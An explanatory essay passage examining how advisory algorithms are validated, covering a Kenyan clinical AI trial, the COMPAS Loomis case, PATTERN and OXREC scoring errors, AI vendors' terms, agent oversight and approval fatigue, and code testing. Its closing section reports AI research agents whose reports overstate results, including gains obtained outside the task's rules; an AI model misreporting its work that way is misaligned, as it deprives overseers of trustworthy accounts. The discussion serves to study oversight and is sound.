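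The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had randomly chosen half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to receive it. For the others it ran silently, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

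Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, or roughly one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These are large gains, but the raters judged the care from the clinicians' notes, so better record-keeping could account for some of them. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters.

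Giving clinicians the tool wasn't enough to get them to act on its warnings. In the first month at Penda, visits ended with a red warning unresolved only slightly less often among clinicians who could see the warnings than among those who couldn't. The rate fell substantially after Penda coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. A hospital that measured only the model's accuracy would not have noticed that clinicians were leaving warnings unresolved.

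The patients didn't report a clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinicians didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial with patients' health as its main outcome. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. A panel of Kenyan family physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days, for instance because the symptoms hadn't resolved or the clinician had missed a diagnosis.

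Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). On these raw figures, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI. But after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds were 23% lower with AI (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The two results can point in opposite directions because the trial randomised clinicians rather than patients, and the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Kawangware clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

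| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 failures in 3,000 (3%) | 40 failures in 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 10 failures in 1,000 (1%) | 45 failures in 3,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 100 failures in 4,000 (2.5%) | 85 failures in 4,000 (2.1%) |

AI does better at each clinic but worse overall, because more of its patients come from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Something similar probably happened in the trial, though differences between individual clinicians may have contributed too, so the raw figures aren't good evidence that the tool causes treatment failures. The adjusted figure is the better guide, but its confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of treatment failure to an 8% increase, so the trial doesn't establish that the tool prevents failures.

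In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts did give higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with the tool. This might not show up in patients' health for several reasons. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. Other mistakes cause harm only after 14 days. The researchers had also designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Detecting modest effects on deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

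Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases. This looks like large-scale under-reliance, although it wouldn't have been right to follow every warning, since 42 were at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The review covered only red warnings, so it didn't measure how often the tool marked a bad decision green.

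Even in this trial, the researchers set no formal rules for stopping early if the tool proved effective, because it advised clinicians and didn't manage patients automatically. This doesn't seem like a serious gap, since an independent board still monitored safety and could recommend stopping the trial.

### The dispute over an insurer's "guide"

Much less is known about nH Predict, which estimates how long patients will need care after they leave hospital, such as a stay in a nursing home. The tool came from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it used the estimates to cut off payment for care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide that helps staff tell families and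 care providers what a patient may need.

In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling was not a finding that UnitedHealth had misused the tool. A US Senate subcommittee had reported in 2024 that the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, but those figures don't establish that nH Predict caused the increase.

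The families also allege that the tool has an error rate of over 90%, because patients who appeal a denial win more than nine times in ten. Even if the appeal figure is correct, it isn't the tool's error rate, because by the families' own account only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases. Comparing predicted stays with actual stays could also make the tool look more accurate than it is. If payment stops on the predicted day and the patient goes home because the family can't afford to continue, the stay will match the prediction whether or not the patient was ready to leave.

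## How have courts and governments tested recidivism risk scores?

A recidivism score estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime, usually by comparing that person with people whose later records are known. Like nH Predict's estimates, these scores are hard to check because the decisions they inform affect the outcome. For example, a defendant whom a judge sends to prison has little chance to reoffend outside it. Even so, researchers have tested recidivism scores more thoroughly than most advisory systems.

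Northpointe's COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the risk of pretrial misconduct, of any new crime and of a violent crime, each from 1 to 10. A 10 puts the defendant in the riskiest tenth of a comparison group and is not a probability. In Wisconsin, corrections staff attach the scores as a bar chart to the presentence report, which the judge reads before sentencing. Other scores go to judges who decide on bail, to probation officers and to prison staff.

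### *State v. Loomis*

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. His presentence report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor cited the scores as a factor in the sentence. The judge mentioned them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

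Loomis argued that the judge's use of COMPAS violated his right to due process. He said that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret, that the score described a group and not him as an individual, and that it took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 answers listed in his report, such as his number of arrests, and argue that the resulting score was wrong. The court also held that a score considered with other evidence gives a judge more complete information about the individual, and that a tool that ignored gender would misjudge both men and women, since men reoffend more often on average.

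But the court ruled that judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They also may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

It is hard to see how a judge could follow all of this. The court also allows judges to use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, but a judge who diverts people with low scores and not otherwise similar people with high scores is using the score to decide who goes to prison. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a distinction that nobody but the judge can easily check. *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, a ProPublica report republished by Urban Milwaukee, reports law professor Christopher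 Slobogin's prediction that a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely, other things being equal.

The court also ordered that every presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry written cautions:

- The developer has withheld how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
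- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- The developer designed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

### Can a warning replace a validation study?

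Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012. Four years later, the state hadn't completed a study of whether the scores predicted reoffending there. The court let judges consider the scores at sentencing without waiting for the study, but told them it hadn't been completed.

The court had some good reasons for allowing the scores with a caution. It was reviewing one man's sentence and said it was in no position to judge the science, and the studies disagreed. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study for the same department found that the general scale reached an AUC of 0.70, the conventional standard, but the violence scale did not. New York had found COMPAS's accuracy satisfactory. Judges would still have to estimate risk without the scores, and the court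 worried about relying on intuition, which nobody had validated either. The court also meant the caution to be temporary, since courts could remove or revise it once Wisconsin had done its own validation study.

Loomis was also a weak case for a stricter rule. The trial judge had said that the score did not change the outcome, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that Loomis would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

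But a judge can't learn from a warning how often defendants with a given score are arrested again. A Wisconsin study might find that 60% of defendants who score 8 are arrested again within two years, or that only 35% are (both figures are invented), and a judge could use either number. A judge who learns only that nobody has done the study can ignore the score, discount it by an arbitrary amount or read it as before. The court expected the warnings to help judges "better assess the accuracy" of the scores, but knowing that a study is missing doesn't help a judge work out whether the scores are too high or too low.

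The warning also doesn't make anyone responsible for doing the study. The court wrote that places that use these tools must be able to maintain them and monitor their accuracy, but it set no deadline or penalty, so the ruling allows Wisconsin to keep printing the warning indefinitely without a study.

Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had refused a brief from Northpointe, although it "needed all the help it could get". Her proposal would make judges think harder about the score, but they still couldn't test it on one defendant. Northpointe, now called equivant, subtitled its account of the case, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", but quoted the court's condition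 about observing the limitations and cautions.

### How accurate is COMPAS?

Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016). Its reporters compared the COMPAS scores of about 7,200 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk. By that definition, COMPAS was right about 65% of the time.

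| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the middle rows. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk rating. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely to have a low rating. Northpointe's researchers (Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, 2016) replied that the bottom row was the fair comparison, because a judge sees the rating and not the outcome. A higher-risk rating meant roughly the same chance of arrest for both groups. The two sides mostly used the same data but disagreed about which percentages mattered.

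Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's data also included too many people who reoffended, which raised the measured reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. This hardly affects the middle rows, but it makes the percentages in the top and bottom rows too high.

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with the predictions of 400 amateurs recruited online. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants that gave their age, sex and criminal history. The participants were right 62% of the time on average. The majority view of the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS. A simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions also reached 67%. Justice Abrahamson had cited a similar finding in *Loomis*, that four facts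 about a person's age, gender and arrests predicted recidivism as well as COMPAS did.

COMPAS could still be useful, since a judge could do worse than either method, but these results weaken the case for a secret formula when a public one with two inputs performs as well. The comparison may also overstate how well judges predict, because Dressel and Farid told participants after every case whether they had been right, feedback that judges rarely get. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with and without this feedback. On violent crime, people without feedback were right about 60% of the time and COMPAS about 89%. So few defendants were arrested for violence that predicting no violence for anyone would have been about as accurate as COMPAS. Participants did far worse because they expected much more violence than there was.

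### Why equal calibration and equal error rates conflict

No developer could have fully satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe, as an invented example shows. A tool rates people in two groups as high or low risk. In both groups, 60% of people rated high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those rated low risk, so a rating means the same thing in either group. The groups differ only in their overall reoffending rates, which are 50% for group A and 40% for group B.

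| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| High rating | 750 (450 reoffend) | 500 (300 reoffend) |
| Low rating | 250 (50 reoffend) | 500 (100 reoffend) |
| High rating, among those who don't reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 600 (33%) |
| Low rating, among those who reoffend | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

Among people who will never reoffend, those in group A are almost twice as likely to get a high rating as those in group B. This happens because more people in group A reoffend, not because anyone deliberately skewed the ratings. A rating that means the same thing for both groups has to put more of group A in the high category, and some of those ratings will be wrong.

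Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, wrote the relationship as an equation. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV is the positive predictive value of a high rating, FPR is the share of non-reoffenders with a high rating and FNR is the share of reoffenders with a low one, then

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For group A this gives 1 × 0.67 × 0.9, or 60%. Two groups with the same PPV but different values of *p* can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR unless the tool never wrongly rates anyone high. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores with many levels.

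If the developer changed the ratings so that group A had group B's error rates, a high rating would mean a 69% chance of reoffending in group A and still 60% in group B. A judge would have to read the same rating differently depending on the defendant's group, which is what Northpointe objected to.

The arithmetic doesn't establish that COMPAS is fair, and these studies measure arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, part of the difference in *p* comes from policing, and a tool can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate that group's risk of committing a crime. Because the fairness measures conflict, a developer and a critic who each report only one measure can make the same tool look fair or biased, even if both report accurate numbers.

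### What happened when judges saw the scores

An accurate score can still fail to improve decisions. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without money bail the default for people at low or moderate risk. Stevenson (*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, 2018) studied more than a million of the state's criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of people released before trial rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased.

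*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that giving Virginia judges a risk score at sentencing led to longer sentences for people with higher scores and shorter ones for people with lower scores. Judges were free to reject this advice, but it still changed how long people spent in prison. The paper found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

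Part of the explanation is that young people reoffend more, which raises their scores, while judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who gives a 19-year-old with a high score a short sentence may accept the prediction but think the defendant less to blame. The *Loomis* court similarly noted that sentences also serve to punish and deter, which a risk score doesn't address. Counting every departure from a score as a failed prediction therefore makes judges look worse at predicting than they are.

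The strongest causal evidence comes from Dane County, also in Wisconsin. Judges there received the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score based on age and criminal history, in a randomly selected half of about 1,900 cases. Imai, Jiang and colleagues report in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023) that the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The results suggested, but did not establish, that the score made judges more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky.

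In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used the trial to test whether the score made judges' decisions more accurate. They measured accuracy by whether judges imposed cash bail on the people who would otherwise have missed court or been arrested again. The score's recommendations didn't improve judges' accuracy, and following them automatically would have been less accurate than the judges were alone. The trial covered one score in one county, and another score might do better. But a county that had checked only the score's AUC wouldn't have known that judges decided just as well without it.

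### PATTERN and a yearly duty to revalidate

Congress set a stricter rule for federal prisons in the First Step Act of 2018, which requires the Justice Department to review, validate and publish the prisons' risk assessment system every year. The tool, PATTERN, rates each prisoner's risk of reoffending as minimum, low, medium or high. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of time credits for every 30 days they take part in approved programmes. Those who stay at minimum or low risk earn another five days, which can bring their release closer.

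The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes several kinds of error found in the first review. The developers had made mistakes in the data behind the tool, and correcting them changed the weights for 37 of the 60 possible answers. About 11% of men and 10% of women in custody would have had a different risk level, and over 4% of each would have crossed the cutoff that affects credits. Separately, the published scoring sheets contained wrong point values, and the Bureau of Prisons had to reassess 1,745 people. Staff also made mistakes adding up points by hand. A computer program that did the same sums gave more than 20% of people in custody a different risk level from the one on file.

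PATTERN's headline accuracy was little affected by these problems. Its AUCs were 0.77 to 0.79 in the version with the data errors and 0.75 to 0.79 in the corrected version. An AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk, so it can stay high even when thousands of people are assigned the wrong risk level. The reviewers found the problems by examining the developers' data and code and comparing the results with the scores that staff had recorded.

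The National Institute of Justice published the errors in January 2021, but the government didn't formally adopt the corrected version of PATTERN until April 2022, according to the Institute's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). That review, the fourth, tested PATTERN on 40,293 people who had left prison in the 2019 fiscal year and found AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776.

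It also found that PATTERN still overpredicted general reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. In the 2021 review, the tool overpredicted reoffending by 6 to 7% for Black women and underpredicted it by 12 to 15% for Native Americans. In 2022, the Attorney General changed some of the cutoffs between risk levels, which reduced the racial impact without removing it. The Bureau of Prisons is also exploring whether it could use reconviction instead of rearrest as the outcome, which might reduce the differences further. The duty to measure bias hasn't made the government eliminate it, but anyone can look up how large the differences are and whether they are shrinking, while a Wisconsin judge learns only that "some studies" have raised questions.

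A prisoner's PATTERN risk level directly affects the rate at which they earn credits, so the score isn't purely advisory. California's SB 36, a 2019 law on pretrial scores, is a closer comparison with *Loomis* because the judge still decides whether to release someone. The law requires every pretrial agency that uses a risk tool to validate it by July 2021 and at least every three years after that. The agency must measure how accurately the tool predicts missed court dates and new offences, and check for bias by gender, race and ethnicity. These duties apply however much weight judges give the score. SB 36 doesn't set a minimum level of accuracy, so an agency could keep using a tool even after finding that it works badly.

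### The Dutch probation score OXREC

In the Netherlands, three probation organisations advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and offenders. Since 2018, their staff have used OXREC, which uses 13 characteristics, such as age, sex and drug use, to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend within two years. Staff had to complete it in every advisory case, about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The Inspectorate of Justice and Security examined OXREC in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026).

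The inspectors found two errors that had kept the software from working as its designers intended since its launch in 2018. It applied the formula for prisoners to people who weren't in prison, and vice versa, and it gave drug problems too little weight (0.512 instead of 0.571). The probation service had also treated everyone as having no severe mental illness, which made the estimates too low for people who had one.

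To estimate the effect of the faults, the inspectors simulated the possible combinations of answers with and without them. They estimated that OXREC put people in the wrong risk category for general reoffending in about 21% of cases (14% too low and 7% too high), and for violent reoffending in about 6%. The cases were simulated, so the share among real suspects could be higher or lower.

Unlike Wisconsin, the Dutch service had done a local study. The developer tested OXREC on Dutch data before the launch and found an AUC of 0.68, down from 0.75 among the Swedish prisoners on whom it had built the model. That study tested the formula, so it couldn't catch errors in the software that implemented it. The service ran too few software tests to find those errors and never repeated the validation. As with PATTERN, an outsider found the errors by reading the code.

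Staff had little chance of noticing the error. It averaged 5 or 6 percentage points for general reoffending, too small to spot in a single case, and probation officers often don't learn whether the people they assess reoffend. Training material described the score as only a support for their judgment, which they could depart from with reasons. But an internal training podcast compared the reliability of their own judgment to a coin toss, and the software prompted them for their final assessment right after showing the score. That assessment matched OXREC's category in 78% of cases. This figure doesn't measure the tool's influence, because officers might have reached many of the same conclusions alone, though some told the inspectors that the tool could decide their assessment when they were in doubt.

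The service had also fallen short of the GDPR's duty to assess impact, because the impact assessment for its advisory work didn't mention the algorithms. OXREC doesn't keep learning, so the service believed it was not an AI system and didn't prepare for the AI Act. The inspectorate considers it a high-risk AI system, with most of the duties applying from August 2030. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use OXREC to explore where traditional statistics end and AI begins, though a wrong score harms a defendant just as much in either case.

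The probation service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and paused OXREC on 12 February 2026. Its staff now assess risk without the score, using checks such as review by a colleague, and the service intends to bring OXREC back once it has made all the improvements. In a letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), the state secretary repeated the service's description of the tool as a "mirror" for its staff and expressed regret about the wrong categories. The letter adds that nobody can now establish whether the errors changed the advice, because the advice was always based on a human judgment that can't be reconstructed.

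That is probably true of any one case. But the inspectors note that the service could have retrained OXREC on the data it has collected since 2018. It could also use the data to recalculate the scores, find the people the software had put in the wrong category, and compare the advice about them with the advice about similar people who were categorized correctly. The comparison could show whether the errors had made the advice harsher or more lenient overall, though not what an officer would have written about a particular defendant with the correct score.

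## Who checks the output of coding and research assistants?

The Dutch inspectors could test OXREC because it did one job with a fixed formula. A coding or research assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or GitHub Copilot does a different job for almost every user, and no inspectorate examines most of that work. The companies that develop these assistants use contracts to make checking mainly the user's responsibility.

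### What the terms of use ask of users

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside most of Europe, a person "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" before using or sharing it. Users also agree to rely on the output at their own risk. If the output causes a loss, OpenAI limits its liability, as far as the law allows, to $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater.

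OpenAI's terms ban individual users from using output about a person to make important decisions about them, including decisions on jobs, credit and medical care. A recruiter would break the terms by pasting the 400 résumés from the earlier example into a personal ChatGPT account and asking for a ranking, even if the recruiter then read every résumé.

OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating the output's accuracy. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users agree not to rely on any output without independently confirming it, and the company warns that wrong answers can look accurate because they are so detailed. A 2025 copy of Anthropic's business terms requires customers to pass a similar warning on to their own users. Microsoft's October 2025 terms for Copilot went further and described the product as "for entertainment purposes only",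 according to *AI Companies Warn Users Not to Rely on AI Outputs*.

The on-screen notices are shorter. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the main chat services tell users the system can make mistakes and recommend checking important information.

All of this concerns single outputs. A user who checks carefully finds out whether one answer is right, but not how often the assistant gets such questions wrong. The user also doesn't have to record the result. OpenAI's clause for businesses comes closer to local validation, but it doesn't specify a test. OpenAI also has little reason to enforce the clause, since it mostly protects OpenAI if something goes wrong.

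It would be unreasonable to expect a developer to check every answer, and the user often knows best what the answer is for. But a developer can still take on some of the risk of output it hasn't read. OpenAI agrees to cover business customers, with exceptions, if somebody sues them because its output infringes a copyright or another intellectual property right. It has chosen not to do the same for accuracy.

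OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular products. Clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare must exercise their own judgment "without relying primarily or solely on the output", and must not use it to analyse medical images or signals. These conditions closely follow two of the four criteria that exempt decision-support software from medical device review in the US. OpenAI doesn't give the exemption as its reason, but the exemption depends partly on the developer's intent, and terms like these are an easy way to record that intent.

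### What the same companies advertise

Developers' advertising is more confident. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the launch page for Anthropic's November models, where the company reports that testers found the models communicate more clearly than earlier ones. The testimonials describe the models finding problems that others miss. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved OpenAI's researchers several weeks. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that this claim doesn't appear in GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page system card, the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.

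GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents presents Copilot's code review as a way to merge code sooner and improve its quality. It also warns that the feature may miss problems, report ones that don't exist and suggest insecure code.

An assistant can save weeks of work and still make mistakes every day, so advertising the savings does not contradict contract terms that require customers to check the output. But a programmer who independently confirmed every line would lose much of the time the assistant was supposed to save. The customers who gain the most speed may therefore be those who check least, and companies can advertise that speed while their terms make the customer responsible for the resulting errors.

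### From suggestions to agents

GitHub Copilot began as a tool that suggested code as a programmer typed. Under its older terms, whether to use a suggestion was "entirely your decision" (quoted by ConductAtlas, 2026, a site that tracks such documents). GitHub retired those terms for new subscriptions in March 2026 and now describes its agents as going "beyond suggestion and conversation". An agent here is an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as editing files and running commands.

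| Product | What it does without approval | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot inline suggestions | Shows code in the editor | Whether to accept the code |
| Copilot CLI, used from a command line | Works out the next step | Whether the agent may change a file or run a command |
| Copilot cloud agent | Writes code, runs tests and opens a pull request (a proposal to change a project's code) | What task to assign, and whether to merge the result |
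| ChatGPT's agentic features | Takes actions and shares content for the user | What access and limits to give the agent, and what to review |

The advisory label fits the first row well. A suggested line does nothing until the programmer accepts it, and reading one line takes seconds. In Baum and Laux's terms, the programmer is a necessary part of the process. The cloud agent's user is still necessary for the merge, but by then the agent has made hundreds of small choices that nobody approved. In the last row, the person may only be a corrector, who can stop the agent or repair the damage.

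In an earlier version of its *Consumer Terms of Service*, Anthropic told users not to rely on outputs without confirming their accuracy. The current version extends this to "Actions", which include manipulating software and interacting with other systems. Users can check advice before following it, but if an agent has already sent an email or deleted a folder, they can only find out afterwards whether it was a mistake.

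OpenAI's new clause on agents is more realistic, since it describes the user as an overseer. The user must give clear instructions, set limits and review what the agent does, with "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". It is unclear whether people can do this. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce more plans, tool calls and reasoning than anyone can follow, and that users who keep getting requests for permission develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading them. They also revive the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about factories and aircraft that the better an automated system works, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails.

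Mitchell and colleagues' position paper takes some of its evidence on coding agents from developers' accounts of their own experience. It is more convincing on why oversight is hard than on how often oversight fails. They want developers to add deliberate pauses and better displays, and deployers to rotate reviewers and train them to notice fatigue. They also argue that no test before release can cover everything an agent might do. If so, someone needs to monitor the agent in use, and a tired user who clicks "allow" is poorly placed to do that.

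### What tests and code review catch

Code is easier to check than most advice because people can run it. A unit test runs a small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Good tests consistently catch crashes and wrong results, and they show when a change breaks something that used to work.

Tests only catch the errors somebody thought to test for. Suppose a shop wants to take 10% off orders over €100, but an assistant misreads this as €100 or more and writes the code that way. If it also writes the test, the test may check that an order of exactly €100 gets the discount, and the wrong code will pass. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that most of the people Clark meets at the leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems, and that they increasingly have AI write the tests and check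 the code too.

Ordinary tests are also poor at finding security holes, because a program can do everything its users want and still let an attacker in. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 200 feature requests from real projects. One agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working solutions for 61% of the requests, but solutions that were both working and secure for only about 10%. The tasks were unusually risky, since human programmers had introduced vulnerabilities when doing them, and newer models may well do better. Still, a team that ran only the functional tests would have accepted many of the insecure solutions.

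Even tests that experts have selected contain errors. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that gives an agent real problems from open-source projects and runs tests on its fixes. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the score gaps between neighbouring agents in its top ten are smaller than the errors in the tests. Pass-or-fail results can also hide large differences. When Hu reran another benchmark, models that tied on pass or fail differed more than tenfold on the quantity being measured. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, are broken. The tests in an ordinary company's software get far less scrutiny than these.

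Code review can catch some of what tests miss. A colleague reading the discount code might know what the shop wanted, or notice that nobody will be able to maintain the code. In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. They would have rejected about half. They also rejected some human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, so part of that figure reflects strict or inconsistent reviewers. The models were from 2024 and 2025.

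GitHub warns that Copilot's code review may miss problems "especially where changes are large or complex", and asks users to supplement it with careful human review. Agents tend to produce large or complex changes. An AI reviewer is faster than a human and doesn't get bored, but its review adds little if it misreads the request in the same way as the AI that wrote the code.

### How often people approve or merge AI work

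Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. It had earlier found that experienced users let the agent act without asking permission in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but also interrupted it more often.

Anthropic's 93% acceptance figure doesn't show whether users check requests before accepting them. If 93 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful user would accept 93, but so could someone who accepts nearly everything and happens to refuse a few. Similarly, the fact that experienced users interrupt more often doesn't prove that they stop the right actions.

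Data on merged code have the same limitation. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), Watanabe and colleagues examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. The projects merged 84% of them, and 55% of those went in exactly as submitted. A maintainer may have studied an unchanged pull request for an hour or merged it unread. GitHub records who merged the code and when, but not whether that person read or understood it, so these figures don't show how much AI-written code is merged unread.

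### Developers who thought they were faster

In early 2025, METR tested whether users can tell if an AI assistant helps them. It studied 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude models that are now long out of date.

Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20%. In fact they took 19% longer with AI than without it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

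This isn't evidence about today's assistants. METR began a larger experiment later in 2025 and reported in February 2026 that AI was probably speeding developers up by then. The returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, although the confidence interval included no effect. Many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which made the experiment hard to run and led METR to suspect that its figures understated the benefit. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of models relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

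The gap between the developers' impressions and the measured times has held up better. The developers had done the work themselves and knew their projects, yet they misjudged whether the assistant sped them up or slowed them down. The trial measured speed, not errors, but a developer has more direct experience of how long a task took than of a bug that nobody has found yet. A company needs its staff's opinions on whether the assistant works well, but it can't use them in place of a measurement.

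### Research agents that overstate their results

Research is harder to check than code. Two experiments from 2026 show how an agent's report can mislead a reader who sees only the report.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. Epoch compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

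Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. After Epoch accounted for the slowdown and excluded gains from outside the task's rules, the figure was 15%.

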